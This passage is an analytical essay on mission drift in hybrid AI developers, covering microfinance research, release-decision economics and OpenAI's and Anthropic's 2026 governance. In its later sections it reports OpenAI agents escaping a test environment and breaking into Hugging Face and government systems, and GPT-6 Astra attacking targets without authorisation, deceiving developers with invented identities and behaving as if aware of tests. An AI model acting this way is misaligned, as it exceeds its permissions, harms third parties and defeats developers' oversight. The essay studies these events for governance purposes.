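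**Quarterly expectations.** Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% higher than in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz called this "not good growth" and estimated from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, that the news had reduced the company's value by about 4%. Anthropic's shares fell 6% before the market opened on the day after their debut, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026) reported that they rose 11% to $91.88 on 4 December, so they had closed slightly below the offer price the day before.

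Public shareholders who dislike Anthropic's results cannot replace its board, since the founders and the trust hold most of the power to elect it. The share price can still influence managers, because a fall makes every employee with shares poorer and forces Anthropic to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. A safety delay that reduced one quarter's growth would now lower the share price within hours.

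### Can more capital serve the mission?

OpenAI argues that growth and the mission are largely the same thing. "This is commercial scale, and it is mission scale," it wrote when it announced the $122 billion, arguing that the fastest way to spread AI's benefits is to get useful AI to people early. Taylor adds that the company's success will make the Foundation's stake worth more, so the Foundation can give more away. This argument is convenient for OpenAI because it would justify almost any profitable product.

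A developer that thinks AI is dangerous has a better argument for raising capital. If other companies will build powerful AI anyway, a careful developer may do more good by keeping up with them. It can study the most capable models, refuse to allow some uses of its own models and show that customers will buy a safer product. Keeping up takes capital, and a laboratory that falls years behind has little influence on what the leaders do.

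Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is some evidence for this. Nolan reports that Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, with mixed results so far. The refusal mattered partly because the government wanted Anthropic's models. It would hardly have noticed the same refusal from a small laboratory. The dispute did not frighten investors away, since Anthropic raised $65 billion in May.

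Critics reply that a careful developer has to be willing to slow down at some point, and that raising so much money makes this harder. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will slow the most advanced AI development only as part of an industry-wide effort. He also says that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Those rivals can make the same argument about Anthropic, so each company's fundraising gives the others a reason to raise more.

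The spending commitments make the problem worse. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing. The share sales added almost $118 billion before fees, for a total of about $249 billion against computing commitments of roughly $800 billion. Most of the remainder will have to come from customers or new investors, which would make a long pause very expensive. In 2019 OpenAI said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values to avoid a competitive race, even if its investors got nothing. That promise would be much harder to keep now that OpenAI has sold ordinary shares for tens of billions of dollars.

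I think the case for staying at the frontier is reasonable, but it justifies raising money only if the developer can still afford to act on its concerns afterwards. A hybrid can plan for this by raising slightly more than it needs. Suppose a medical charity's company earns $24 million a year from a dementia test and may one day have to withdraw it for six months to investigate a fault, losing $12 million in revenue. If investors value the company at $200 million before investing, it could raise that amount by selling about 5.7% of its shares. The charity should also require its own consent before the company spends the reserve on anything else, because a growing business can always find other uses for the money.

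## Recognising mission drift

A financial reserve protects a mission only if the people in charge still want to use it for that mission. Their priorities can change over several years without anyone deciding to change them. Mission drift is a lasting shift of resources and decisions away from the stated mission, whether or not the mission statement changes.

Mission drift is hard for an organisation's own staff to notice because most of the steps make sense on their own. The medical charity with the dementia test might postpone a study of a rare disease so that its scientists can fix the test's software. It might do so again the next year because customers are waiting. After five years, nobody at the charity knows how to run the study, so dropping it seems sensible.

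A hybrid can also drift towards charity by neglecting its income, as Wolf and Mair (2019) point out in *Purpose, Commitment and Coordination Around Small Wins*. This usually shows up in the accounts. Drift towards commerce is harder to catch because it tends to improve the accounts.

### How organisations drift

Most research on drift concerns social enterprises, which are businesses with a social purpose. *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises* (Cornforth, 2014) traces drift to heavy dependence on one provider of resources and to the conflicting expectations of the charitable and business worlds. Ebrahim and colleagues treat drift as a problem of accountability, because a hybrid organisation must account for both its social and financial performance to several groups with different interests. Both are theories of how drift happens and don't estimate how often it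 occurs.

**Dependence on one funder or customer.** Suppose a charity that tests AI models earns 60% of its income from one developer. Losing that developer would mean dismissing half the staff, so managers start guessing what it would dislike and propose fewer tests that might embarrass it. Researchers learn not to suggest such tests. The developer may never have made a threat or even noticed the change. An investor who pays in stages can have the same effect. Wolf and Mair add that investors and funders can go elsewhere, whereas the people a hybrid is supposed to help often cannot, so managers have more reason to worry about the funders.

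**Hiring and promotion.** A growing commercial arm needs salespeople and product managers, and usually hires them from ordinary companies. Their results are easy to see, so they win promotions and then hire people with similar careers. Some of the researchers who joined for the mission find that their managers no longer understand their work, and leave. Eventually the staff make decisions the founders would not have made, even if the rules have not changed.

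**Targets that measure revenue better than mission progress.** Revenue can be measured every month, while progress on a research mission may take years to show. A manager with a sales target and a vague instruction to advance safety will probably concentrate on sales.

A badly chosen mission target can cause drift too. Some social enterprises hire long-term unemployed people and prepare them for ordinary jobs. Wolf and Mair warn that if such an enterprise aims for a high job-placement rate, it may come to favour people who work well under pressure and gradually drop those with mental or physical illnesses. Its placement rate would then rise even though it had stopped helping the people who needed it most.

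Measuring progress on the mission can help an organisation recognise drift. Battilana (2018), in *Cracking the organizational challenge of pursuing joint social and financial goals*, describes an outsourcing business in Cambodia that set separate social and business goals. It counted the disadvantaged people it hired, the scholarships they took up and the staff who moved on to other jobs, and it employed a full-time director to monitor these figures. When the board saw from the figures that the business had missed its social goals, it gave those goals more attention. A research charity has fewer obvious things to count, but it could record how many studies it finished and whether it published the unwelcome results.

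Directors tend to recruit people they know, so a board's members can end up sharing one background. If the directors have all worked in finance, they will probably notice a weak sales forecast sooner than a weak experiment, and managers will prepare for the questions they expect from the board.

Mair, Mayer and Lutz (2015), in *Navigating Institutional Plurality*, surveyed social enterprises in the network of the Schwab Foundation, which supports social entrepreneurs. Of the 169 they approached, 70 replied. Enterprises that identified strongly with either business or charity mostly adopted the usual board for that sector, while the others combined the two kinds or tried something new. Mair and her colleagues speculate that some of the enterprises with conventional boards are hybrids mainly for show. The survey looked at each enterprise only once, so it cannot establish whether one-sided boards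 cause drift. Wolf and Mair report that diversity can set groups of directors against each other, which is a risk for mixed boards.

### What happened to the microfinance lenders

Microfinance lenders, which make small loans to poor people, provide some of the best evidence on mission drift. Many began as charities and later became companies. One of the first was the Bolivian charity PRODEM, whose lending business became a shareholder-owned bank, Banco Solidario (BancoSol), in 1992.

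Battilana and Dorado compared BancoSol with another Bolivian lender, Caja Los Andes, in *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (2010). BancoSol hired former social workers and former bankers. The social workers cared most about lending to poor entrepreneurs and the bankers about repayment and interest, and their disagreements became personal. Los Andes preferred to hire people with little experience of either kind of work and trained them itself. It gave its employees both social and commercial responsibilities and rewarded them for the combined result. According to Battilana, it managed to pursue both aims through the late 1990s and early 2000s.

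The study concludes that hiring and training are crucial early on but can reduce conflict only to a limited extent. It covers only two lenders, and they differed in more than their hiring. A research laboratory would also struggle to copy Los Andes because, besides graduates it can train, it needs experienced researchers, who arrive with firm views about what the work is for.

*Organizing logic multiplicity in hybrid organizations* (Pinz, 2024), a study of seven nonprofit lenders in Peru and seven in Bolivia, also emphasises a culture that brings different aims together. This is plausible, but division is hard to use as a warning sign because a lender in trouble will probably look divided whether the division caused the trouble or resulted from it.

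In 2007 the owners of the Mexican lender Banco Compartamos sold shares in it to the public. Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance mission drift?*, write that the sale made a handful of people a fortune of $450 million. This exaggerates the private gain, because the sellers also included two nonprofits, the American organisation Accion and the charity that had founded the bank. But the money went to the owners rather than to the bank, and much of the bank's value came from charging poor borrowers more than 80% a year in interest.

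Compartamos's defenders could say its profits would attract more capital to microfinance, which would then reach more poor people. Its critics could say the borrowers had paid for the owners' gains. Both could agree that it still made small loans to poor women. People objected to the price of those loans, so anyone who looked only at loan size would have found no drift.

Average loan size is still the usual measure of drift, because better-off customers generally borrow more. Mersland and Strøm used it to study 379 lenders in 74 countries, with data from 1998 to 2008 adjusted for differences in local prices. The average loan was just under $750, and half of the loan figures were below $332. According to MicroCapital's summary of the study, the average fell by 2.2% between 1999 and 2007. Average income per person in developing countries almost doubled over roughly the same period, so loans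 became much smaller relative to incomes.

Microfinance lenders did not move towards cities or away from group loans, which suit people without collateral, but they did report a weaker preference for lending to women. Overall, this is decent evidence against the claim that such lenders inevitably abandon the poor.

Mersland and Strøm found that loans got larger when a lender's average profit rose, so their results don't show that profit is harmless. Loans also got larger when average costs rose, and costs mattered more. Arranging a $100 loan can take almost as much work as arranging a $1,000 loan, so a lender with high costs has a strong reason to look for richer customers. A hybrid that keeps its costs down may therefore protect its mission better than one that only promises not to seek profit.

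*Mission Drift in Microfinance* (2009) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from data on 600 lenders in 84 countries. It finds that rapidly commercialising lenders made larger loans as their mix of clients changed. Both results could be true, since an industry average would hide a shift away from the poor by the most commercial lenders if most others kept serving them. The more pessimistic study used data from 2007 alone, so it is weaker evidence about how any particular lender changed.

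The lenders in Mersland and Strøm's study had obtained ratings, mainly to attract outside funding, and may have been better run than other microfinance lenders. Larger loans are also not always a sign of mission drift, because loans can grow when the original customers prosper, which is what a microfinance charity wants.

Oversight may make some difference. In a thesis at Copenhagen Business School, Rosales analysed more than 600 lenders between 2010 and 2012 and found that those with a board committee on social performance made smaller loans and reached more borrowers. But a board that already cares about poor borrowers is more likely to set up such a committee, so the committee itself may have had little effect.

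### When staff time is the scarce resource

Battilana, Sengul, Pache and Model studied French enterprises that hire and train the long-term unemployed. The workers need time on the production line, which earns money and teaches them a job, and time with a social worker, who helps them with housing, health and applications. They can't do both at once. Battilana reports that disputes between the social workers and the commercial staff sometimes threatened to paralyse the enterprises.

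The researchers followed enterprises from 2003 to 2007 and found that a strong early emphasis on the social mission directly improved how well an enterprise helped its workers, but also lowered productivity, which left it less able to help them. Commitment to the mission was therefore not enough. In case studies, they found that one good solution was to give the social and commercial work to separate groups that met regularly to negotiate over the workers' time.

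This seems to contradict the Bolivian study, where the successful lender had everyone do both jobs. The results probably differ because a good loan to a poor trader served both aims at Los Andes, while in the French enterprises more time for one aim usually meant less for the other.

Research hybrids mostly resemble the French enterprises. An engineer who spends March improving a product can't spend March studying whether future models will deceive their developers, even if both tasks are called safety work. A separate research group with its own budget is safer, as long as it regularly meets the product managers and can appeal to the board when they disagree. Without those meetings, the two groups may drift apart, which Wolf and Mair consider likely when organisations keep their social and commercial work separate.

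### Signs an outsider can check

Outsiders can rarely watch these disputes, but they can often see the results. None of the signs below proves drift, because each can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What would be worrying | Innocent explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission wording | A specific promise disappears | Lawyers simplified the text or returned to an older version | Whether the promise survives in the charter or a contract |
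| Budget share | Mission work gets a smaller share each year | The business grew and pays for itself | Whether mission spending rose in dollars, and which requests managers refused |
| Departures | Several senior mission staff leave and give the same reason | Rivals offered more money or more interesting work | Whether they could speak freely, and who replaced them |
| Team closures | A mission team closes and its work stops | Its members carry on the work in other teams | Who now has the authority, staff and budget |
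| Publications | Unfavourable results stop appearing | Publication would help attackers or competitors | Who decides, and whether independent experts see the results |
| Refusals | The organisation never gives up significant revenue for its mission | No hard case arose, or the refusals are confidential | What the board considered refusing, and what refusal would have cost |

Budget shares are particularly easy to misread. Suppose a charity spends $4 million of its $5 million budget on research. Five years later it has a successful business, and the two together spend $10 million of their $50 million budget on research. The share has fallen from 80% to 20%, but research spending is two and a half times as high. That would be a good result for many charities, but not if the research were now mostly product improvements, so an observer needs to know what the $10 million pays for.

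Several signs can also have the same cause. If one reorganisation closes a team, prompts its leader to resign and ends a series of papers, that is one piece of evidence rather than three. Separate events over several years are stronger evidence of drift, especially if the organisation explained each of them differently.

Turning down profitable choices that conflict with the mission is probably the best sign that an organisation still follows it, because each refusal costs money. Battilana gives the example of Avante, a Brazilian microfinance company whose borrowers defaulted more often than it expected. Its managers could have raised interest rates, but they decided to absorb the loss. They expected new mobile technology to restore profits within months, and it did. Their decision is good evidence that the mission influenced them, but not that they would have accepted a permanent loss.

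### The signs at OpenAI

*OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website that grades OpenAI's first year under its agreement with California, accuses the company of removing safety from its mission and dismantling its safety teams. The people behind it want tougher enforcement, so they have little reason to look for innocent explanations, but some of their points are stronger than others.

Fortune reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had changed its mission statement. Older tax returns gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the newer wording, the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

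The removal of "safely" from the mission statement on OpenAI's tax return is weak evidence of drift. OpenAI's 2018 charter already used much the same wording as the new statement, and also discussed safety at length. Lévesque quotes an even earlier version, from the 2016 application for tax exemption, which set the goal of developing AI in whatever way would probably do humanity the most good. In 2025, OpenAI also accepted a legal requirement that its company's directors consider only the mission in safety decisions, which does more for safety than including the word "safely" on a tax return.

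The missing phrase about financial return deserves more attention because it described a real difference between OpenAI and an ordinary company, and it disappeared around the time OpenAI gave investors ordinary shares. The new wording may simply be more accurate, but that would mean the organisation has changed.

**The safety teams.** *OpenAI Report Card* lists four teams that OpenAI dissolved over about two years:

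- Superalignment, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people;
- AGI Readiness, which advised on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for such systems;
- Mission Alignment, which promoted the mission inside and outside the company;
- Preparedness, which assessed catastrophic risks from new models.

The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best documented case. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". In an article on the governance of AI start-ups, Fan and Nguyen list this "superalignment defection" as a consequence of OpenAI's combined nonprofit and for-profit structure. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work into the rest of its research.

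That explanation could be true. Product engineers can easily ignore a small separate team, and moving its members into the groups that build models might give them more influence. But the French study suggests a reason for caution, because researchers who join a product group will have to divide their time between research and product work. OpenAI could support its explanation by publishing how many people still do the work, who leads them and whether that person can delay a product.

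Four team closures are stronger evidence of mission drift than one, but they would be stronger still if the teams had all done the same job. A company might close a team that promotes its mission for reasons unrelated to how it tests models. Of the four teams, Preparedness matters most for the safety of products already on the way to customers. The campaign says that OpenAI closed it shortly before OpenAI's AI agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. The timing looks bad, but it doesn't show that the team would have prevented the attack.

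When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to that amount and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, also said publicly that it had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

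This is stronger evidence than the change in wording, because it concerns a scarce resource that OpenAI could have used for products instead. It is not conclusive, because OpenAI had four years to keep the promise and the complaints came after ten months. A team also needs time to grow before it can use so much computing power.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI's total computing power grew tenfold, 20% of the 2023 amount would be only 2% of the new total, even if the team could use all of it at once. A charity that wants such a promise to last should make it a percentage of each year's total and require an annual account of who used it. It should also decide what happens to the allocation if the team closes.

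In July 2026 OpenAI added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to the boards of both the Foundation and the company. In September Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former director of Ought, joined only the Foundation's board. With his appointment, two of the Foundation's eleven directors did not also sit on the company's board, which met California's requirement about six weeks before the deadline.

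*OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum. It is right about the number, but Christiano's background matters too, because a board of generalists may not know which safety questions to ask. The two finance appointments have an ordinary explanation, since a company that expects to list its shares needs directors who understand capital markets. A more useful test would be whether Christiano can get information that managers would rather withhold.

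There is some evidence against drift at OpenAI. Altman cited safety when he ruled out a stock-market listing in 2026, although much of Amazon's investment depended partly on one. Companies delay listings for many reasons, so this is weaker evidence of commitment to the mission than turning down a profitable product would be. The evidence for drift is still fairly strong. The departures and the complaints about computing power came from people who had worked on the mission inside the company, and they fit the larger change in investors' rights.

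### Do all the leading AI companies choose money?

In her report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that often criticises the AI industry, Lévesque accuses Google and Anthropic as well as OpenAI of putting money first whenever it conflicts with their missions.

One clear exception would refute a claim this strong, and Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models may be one. Lévesque could reply that the refusal helped Anthropic's reputation with other customers. Perhaps it did, but if every expensive refusal counts as good marketing, no evidence could count against her claim.

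In *Coming Soon*, the announcement of the report, Lévesque (2026) makes the more modest claim that corporate structure alone does not force AI companies to follow their missions. The companies' histories support this well. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman but could not keep him out, and the company's profit cap did not last either. Google's history is weaker evidence about special structures, because Google refused to give DeepMind one.

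The cause of mission drift is harder to establish. Lévesque emphasises the enormous cost of AI and the need to raise money for it. That fits OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google can pay for much of its AI work from its advertising profits. If Google behaves the same way, dependence on investors cannot be the whole explanation. Competition may matter more, since a company with plenty of money can still fear losing customers and researchers to a faster rival. If so, a hybrid would need more than patient investors to keep to its mission.

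Lévesque expects stock-market listings to weaken the companies' incentives to put their missions first, but also to give activist shareholders new ways to object. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) likewise treats the pressure for profits after Anthropic's listing as a test of its commitment. The AI Now Institute published Lévesque's report on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic listed its shares, so the prediction is still open. To test it, an observer should record what Anthropic refuses to sell and what it publishes about its models' failures before the pressure takes effect, because a company that drifts will probably also revise its account of what it used to do.

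## Deciding whether a product is safe enough to release

Holding back a finished product is one of the hardest things a company may have to do for its mission. By then it has paid for the development, and customers are waiting. It would also be giving up fairly certain revenue to avoid a danger that is usually uncertain. A hybrid organisation should therefore agree on how it will make release decisions before it has a particular product to consider.

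### Six steps from testing to monitoring

Suppose the medical charity's company has written new software for its dementia test. A careful release would go like this:

1. **Fix the tests and the pass mark in advance.** Before anyone has seen a result, the company writes down that the software may miss at most 5% of early cases. If it waited for the results, it would be tempted to pick a figure that the software had already met.
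2. **Test the final version.** If engineers later change the software to make it faster, the old results may no longer apply, so the testers need to repeat the tests.
3. **Report to someone who does not own the launch date.** The testers send their results straight to a committee of the charity's board, without going through a product manager whose bonus depends on a June launch.
4. **Decide.** The committee approves the release, asks for changes or refuses, and records its reasons.
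5. **Publish.** Doctors can read the results, including the bad ones, when the software goes on sale.
6. **Monitor.** The company tracks mistakes in real use, and a named person can withdraw the software.

Commercial pressure can enter at any step, but it probably does the most damage during testing. Companies tend to set a launch date long before the final version exists. If the engineers finish three weeks late and the date doesn't move, the testers lose three weeks. Even if nobody tells them to lower their standards, the committee then gets a report with few failures, partly because the testers had little time to find any. A simple protection is to promise the testers a fixed period after the final version arrives, say 30 days, so that engineering delays postpone the launch.

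A company can also revise the pass mark when a product is about to miss it, or let managers soften a bad result before the committee reads it. By the time monitoring finds a problem after release, customers depend on the product, so withdrawing it is harder than delaying it would have been.

### Counting the harm to other people

Suppose the testers of a new AI model have done their work well and everyone believes them. They estimate that releasing it carries a 2% chance of causing $200 billion in harm, perhaps by helping criminals shut down banks and hospitals. The company would bear 10% of the harm through lawsuits and lost business, and other people would bear the rest. Waiting two months would cost the company $0.5 billion and cut the chance to 1%.

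| | Society as a whole | The company alone |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm if it releases now | $4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Expected harm if it waits | $2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Saving from waiting | $2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Cost of waiting | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Better choice | Wait | Release |

A company that cares only about profit releases the model, and a committee bound to the mission waits, although they agree on every fact.

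Better safety work would not change the company's decision. Even if two more months of work removed the danger completely, the company would save only $0.4 billion, less than the delay would cost. If the delay halved the danger, waiting would save the company money only if it bore more than 25% of the harm. A law that made developers pay for more of the damage they cause could therefore lead the company to wait, even if the same people made the decision.

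Nobody can measure a 2% chance of something that has never happened, but the estimate could be far too high without changing the committee's decision, because waiting is worthwhile if the true chance is anything above 0.5%. The decision depends more on how much the delay would reduce the chance. If two months would cut it only from 2% to 1.8%, society would save $0.4 billion, which is too little to justify waiting, and the committee should release the model. The committee should therefore ask the testers, as well as the managers, what they would do with the extra time.

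The committee also has to consider what users lose by waiting, which the table leaves out. If going without the model for two months would cost them more than $1.5 billion, releasing it is better for society too.

Putting a charity in charge doesn't guarantee that anyone will count the harm to other people. The delay would cost a foundation that owned 26% of the company $130 million and save it $52 million, so if it looked only at its own wealth, it would release the model too. This is why it matters that OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions.

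### When a rival is about to release

A rival's plans can change the committee's answer only in some circumstances. In the table below, waiting still costs $0.5 billion. The last two rows assume that the chance of harm grows in proportion to the number of customers.

| What the rival does | Chance of harm if the company releases now | Chance if it waits | Saving to society | Committee's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
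| Nothing | 2% | 1% | $2 billion | Wait |
| Releases a model that criminals can use just as well | 2% | 2% | None | Release |
| Releases a model with a separate risk of its own | 2%, plus the rival's | 1%, plus the rival's | $2 billion | Wait |
| Takes a quarter of the customers with a model that carries a 3% risk | 2% | 1.5% | $1 billion | Wait |
| Takes half of the customers with that model | 2% | 2% | None | Release |

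When a quarter of the customers leave, three quarters face a 1% risk and the rest face a 3% risk, which averages 1.5%. Waiting stops being worthwhile once more than 37.5% of customers leave.

Before the committee agrees to hurry a release because a rival is about to launch, it needs to know whether the rival's model makes the same harm possible and how many customers would really switch. Managers usually supply both answers, and they have a reason to overestimate how many customers would leave. The rival may be making the same calculation, in which case both companies could release early only because each expects the other to.

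OpenAI's written policy on this, the Preparedness Framework, sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what safeguards each one requires. When OpenAI updated the framework in April 2025, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, admit the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of several parts of the update, including this clause.

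The third condition is sensible because it allows weaker safeguards roughly when the rival has already made the same harm possible. That is the only case in the table where waiting achieves nothing even if every customer stays. The weakness is that OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. If every careful developer had such a clause, the least careful developer in the industry could set the standard for all of them. A hybrid that wants a similar clause should let its nonprofit's committee decide when to use it.

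OpenAI's charter describes nearly the opposite response when the rival is careful. Not For Private Gain explains that the charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if the project shares OpenAI's values and comes close to building AGI first. The attorneys general made OpenAI Group adopt the charter as its principles, but the commitment is not in the certificate of incorporation, so it does not legally bind the company. Companies seldom think of their closest competitor as the careful one, so the promise to help may never apply.

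Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's plans as also depending on what its rivals do. If the companies reached an agreement, each would lose less by waiting. In September 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reported that Altman had suggested the leading developers might be close to an agreement. Amodei wrote the same week that developers had to improve their models more slowly.

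### Shorter reviews and changing rules at OpenAI

The Decoder noted that the April 2025 update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4. The new framework relied on automated tests, supplemented by in-depth reviews. Automation may be a reasonable defence of shorter reviews, because a computer can run tests in an afternoon that would take people weeks. But automated tests find only the faults that somebody thought to test for, and an expert who spends a month trying to misuse a model can also investigate behaviour that nobody expected.

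The length of a review is therefore weak evidence about its quality. It would be more useful to know how many planned tests were unfinished at launch and whether the testers examined the final version. OpenAI said it would publish two reports with each new model, one on the model's dangerous abilities and a new one on its safeguards. A hybrid could add those two facts to such a report with almost no extra work.

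According to Fortune, the update also made it optional for OpenAI to test whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy, which had been mandatory. OpenAI later published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. It covers "harmful manipulation", which overlaps with the subject of those tests but isn't identical, so the law seems to have brought back part of what the company had made optional. The framework also notes that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, so a committee should know which definition it is applying.

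### The response to the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had missed several warning signs in the preceding weeks.

A committee that meets only to approve launches would have had no reason to discuss the model, because OpenAI had not released it. The incident is a good argument for starting oversight much earlier. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described separate safeguards for three stages: containing models during research; testing and closely monitoring them when staff use them; and preventing misuse once the public can use them.

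The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) already had the authority to cover all three. The California Attorney General (2025) recorded that it oversees safety in both the development and the deployment of models. It can also require safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own thresholds would permit it. This power matters because a threshold covers only the dangers its drafters foresaw.

OpenAI announced its main response on 18 August. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023. OpenAI also paused training on models meant for release for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. It now requires a new kind of monitoring when training its most capable models. Programs check a model's internal activity at every word or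 part of a word it produces, and are meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. The monitoring increases the computing power required by about 20%.

That is a substantial burden for a company short of computing power, and a good sign. It is less encouraging that it was necessary because OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

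Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to describing such incidents as the work of "rogue" agents. They think investigators who concentrate on how the model behaved, rather than on what managers decided, may end up building the company's defence. The missing monitoring supports their point, because somebody at OpenAI decided how closely to watch the model. An investigator can ask who that was, what they knew, and whether the SSC knew too.

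The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's next major model, Astra, tested the framework that the company had just said it was rewriting. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and the company paused work on the model. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the "Critical" rating, which no earlier OpenAI model had received. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

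Two days later, OpenAI began releasing Astra in phases and said the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

OpenAI found a danger, stopped, ran more tests, added stronger safeguards and then released the model gradually, which can be read as a sign that the process worked. But the release began only 16 days after the announcement that the framework no longer fitted OpenAI's models, and a company that wanted its product to pass would also rewrite a threshold just as the product reached it. The rewriting alone proves little, because a rule from 2023 may well need replacing by 2026. An outsider could learn more by applying the old and new rules to the same model. If the new rules would hold back a model that the old ones allowed, OpenAI probably didn't change them to sell more.

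On 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes how the model invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often appeared to know it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

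These findings show that a threshold for dangerous ability covers only part of the problem. A committee also has to consider how often a model does things nobody told it to do. The findings don't prove that OpenAI should have held Astra back, since a model may behave differently under the safeguards customers get.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day the institute reported, OpenAI said it would not release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Jackson adds that it did badly on tests of whether it followed its developers' intentions and was more prone to deception than earlier models.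 The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had entered government websites without permission.

This is the best public evidence that OpenAI will give up revenue for safety. The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expected some people to call it a publicity stunt, but pointed out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, so the publicity was not obviously good for OpenAI.

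It is still hard to tell whether the mission was decisive. After the July incident, several state attorneys general, a Senate subcommittee and the Federal Trade Commission were investigating or soon would be. Another incident could have brought lawsuits, new laws and the loss of large customers. In the worked example, a company that expects to bear more than a quarter of the harm waits even if it cares only about profit. OpenAI may have been in that position in September 2026. A deceptive model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product for business customers. The decision was right whether judged by the mission or by profit, but it doesn't show what OpenAI would do without outside scrutiny.

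It is also unclear what part the nonprofit played. Beaumont's report attributes the delay to concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised, and does not mention the SSC. Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning that the company apparently made it alone. The SSC may have been closely involved in private. It could even have influenced the decision without meeting, because managers who expect a refusal have a reason to hold a model back themselves. But it is very hard for outsiders to assess a power that leaves no public trace. The SSC could solve this by publishing a short statement with each major release, giving the date it received the test results, what it decided and whether it required changes. It could leave out technical details that would help attackers.

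Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but thinks no private company should make it. He argues that a developer always has a financial reason to have the best model on the market, and that governments should judge whether each model is safe enough. The US government had already moved some way in this direction. In June 2026 it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer, according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026). A nonprofit's committee is a weaker check than a regulator because it controls only one company and cannot stop a competitor from taking that company's customers. But it can act before a legislature has agreed on anything.

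Both companies have also begun to give outside evaluators access. Amodei promised in September to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) described a trial with four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce). The trial's protocols cover private discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The rules on conflicts matter particularly for Apollo, because it also sells a product for monitoring AI agents and a large developer could be a valuable customer. Outside assessors help most when they report to someone who does not control the launch date, and much less if they need the company's permission to publish or cannot reach the nonprofit's committee.

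### The postponed stock-market listing

Altman ruled out a 2026 listing on 11 September, about two weeks before the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. He told Fortune that safety concerns made it "an ill-advised moment to go public". Ma reports that he also defended OpenAI's structure, saying the company had put up with its complexity because it needed to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interests. In the same interview, he said he would have no problem standing up to investors if he had to pause or stop development altogether (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*).

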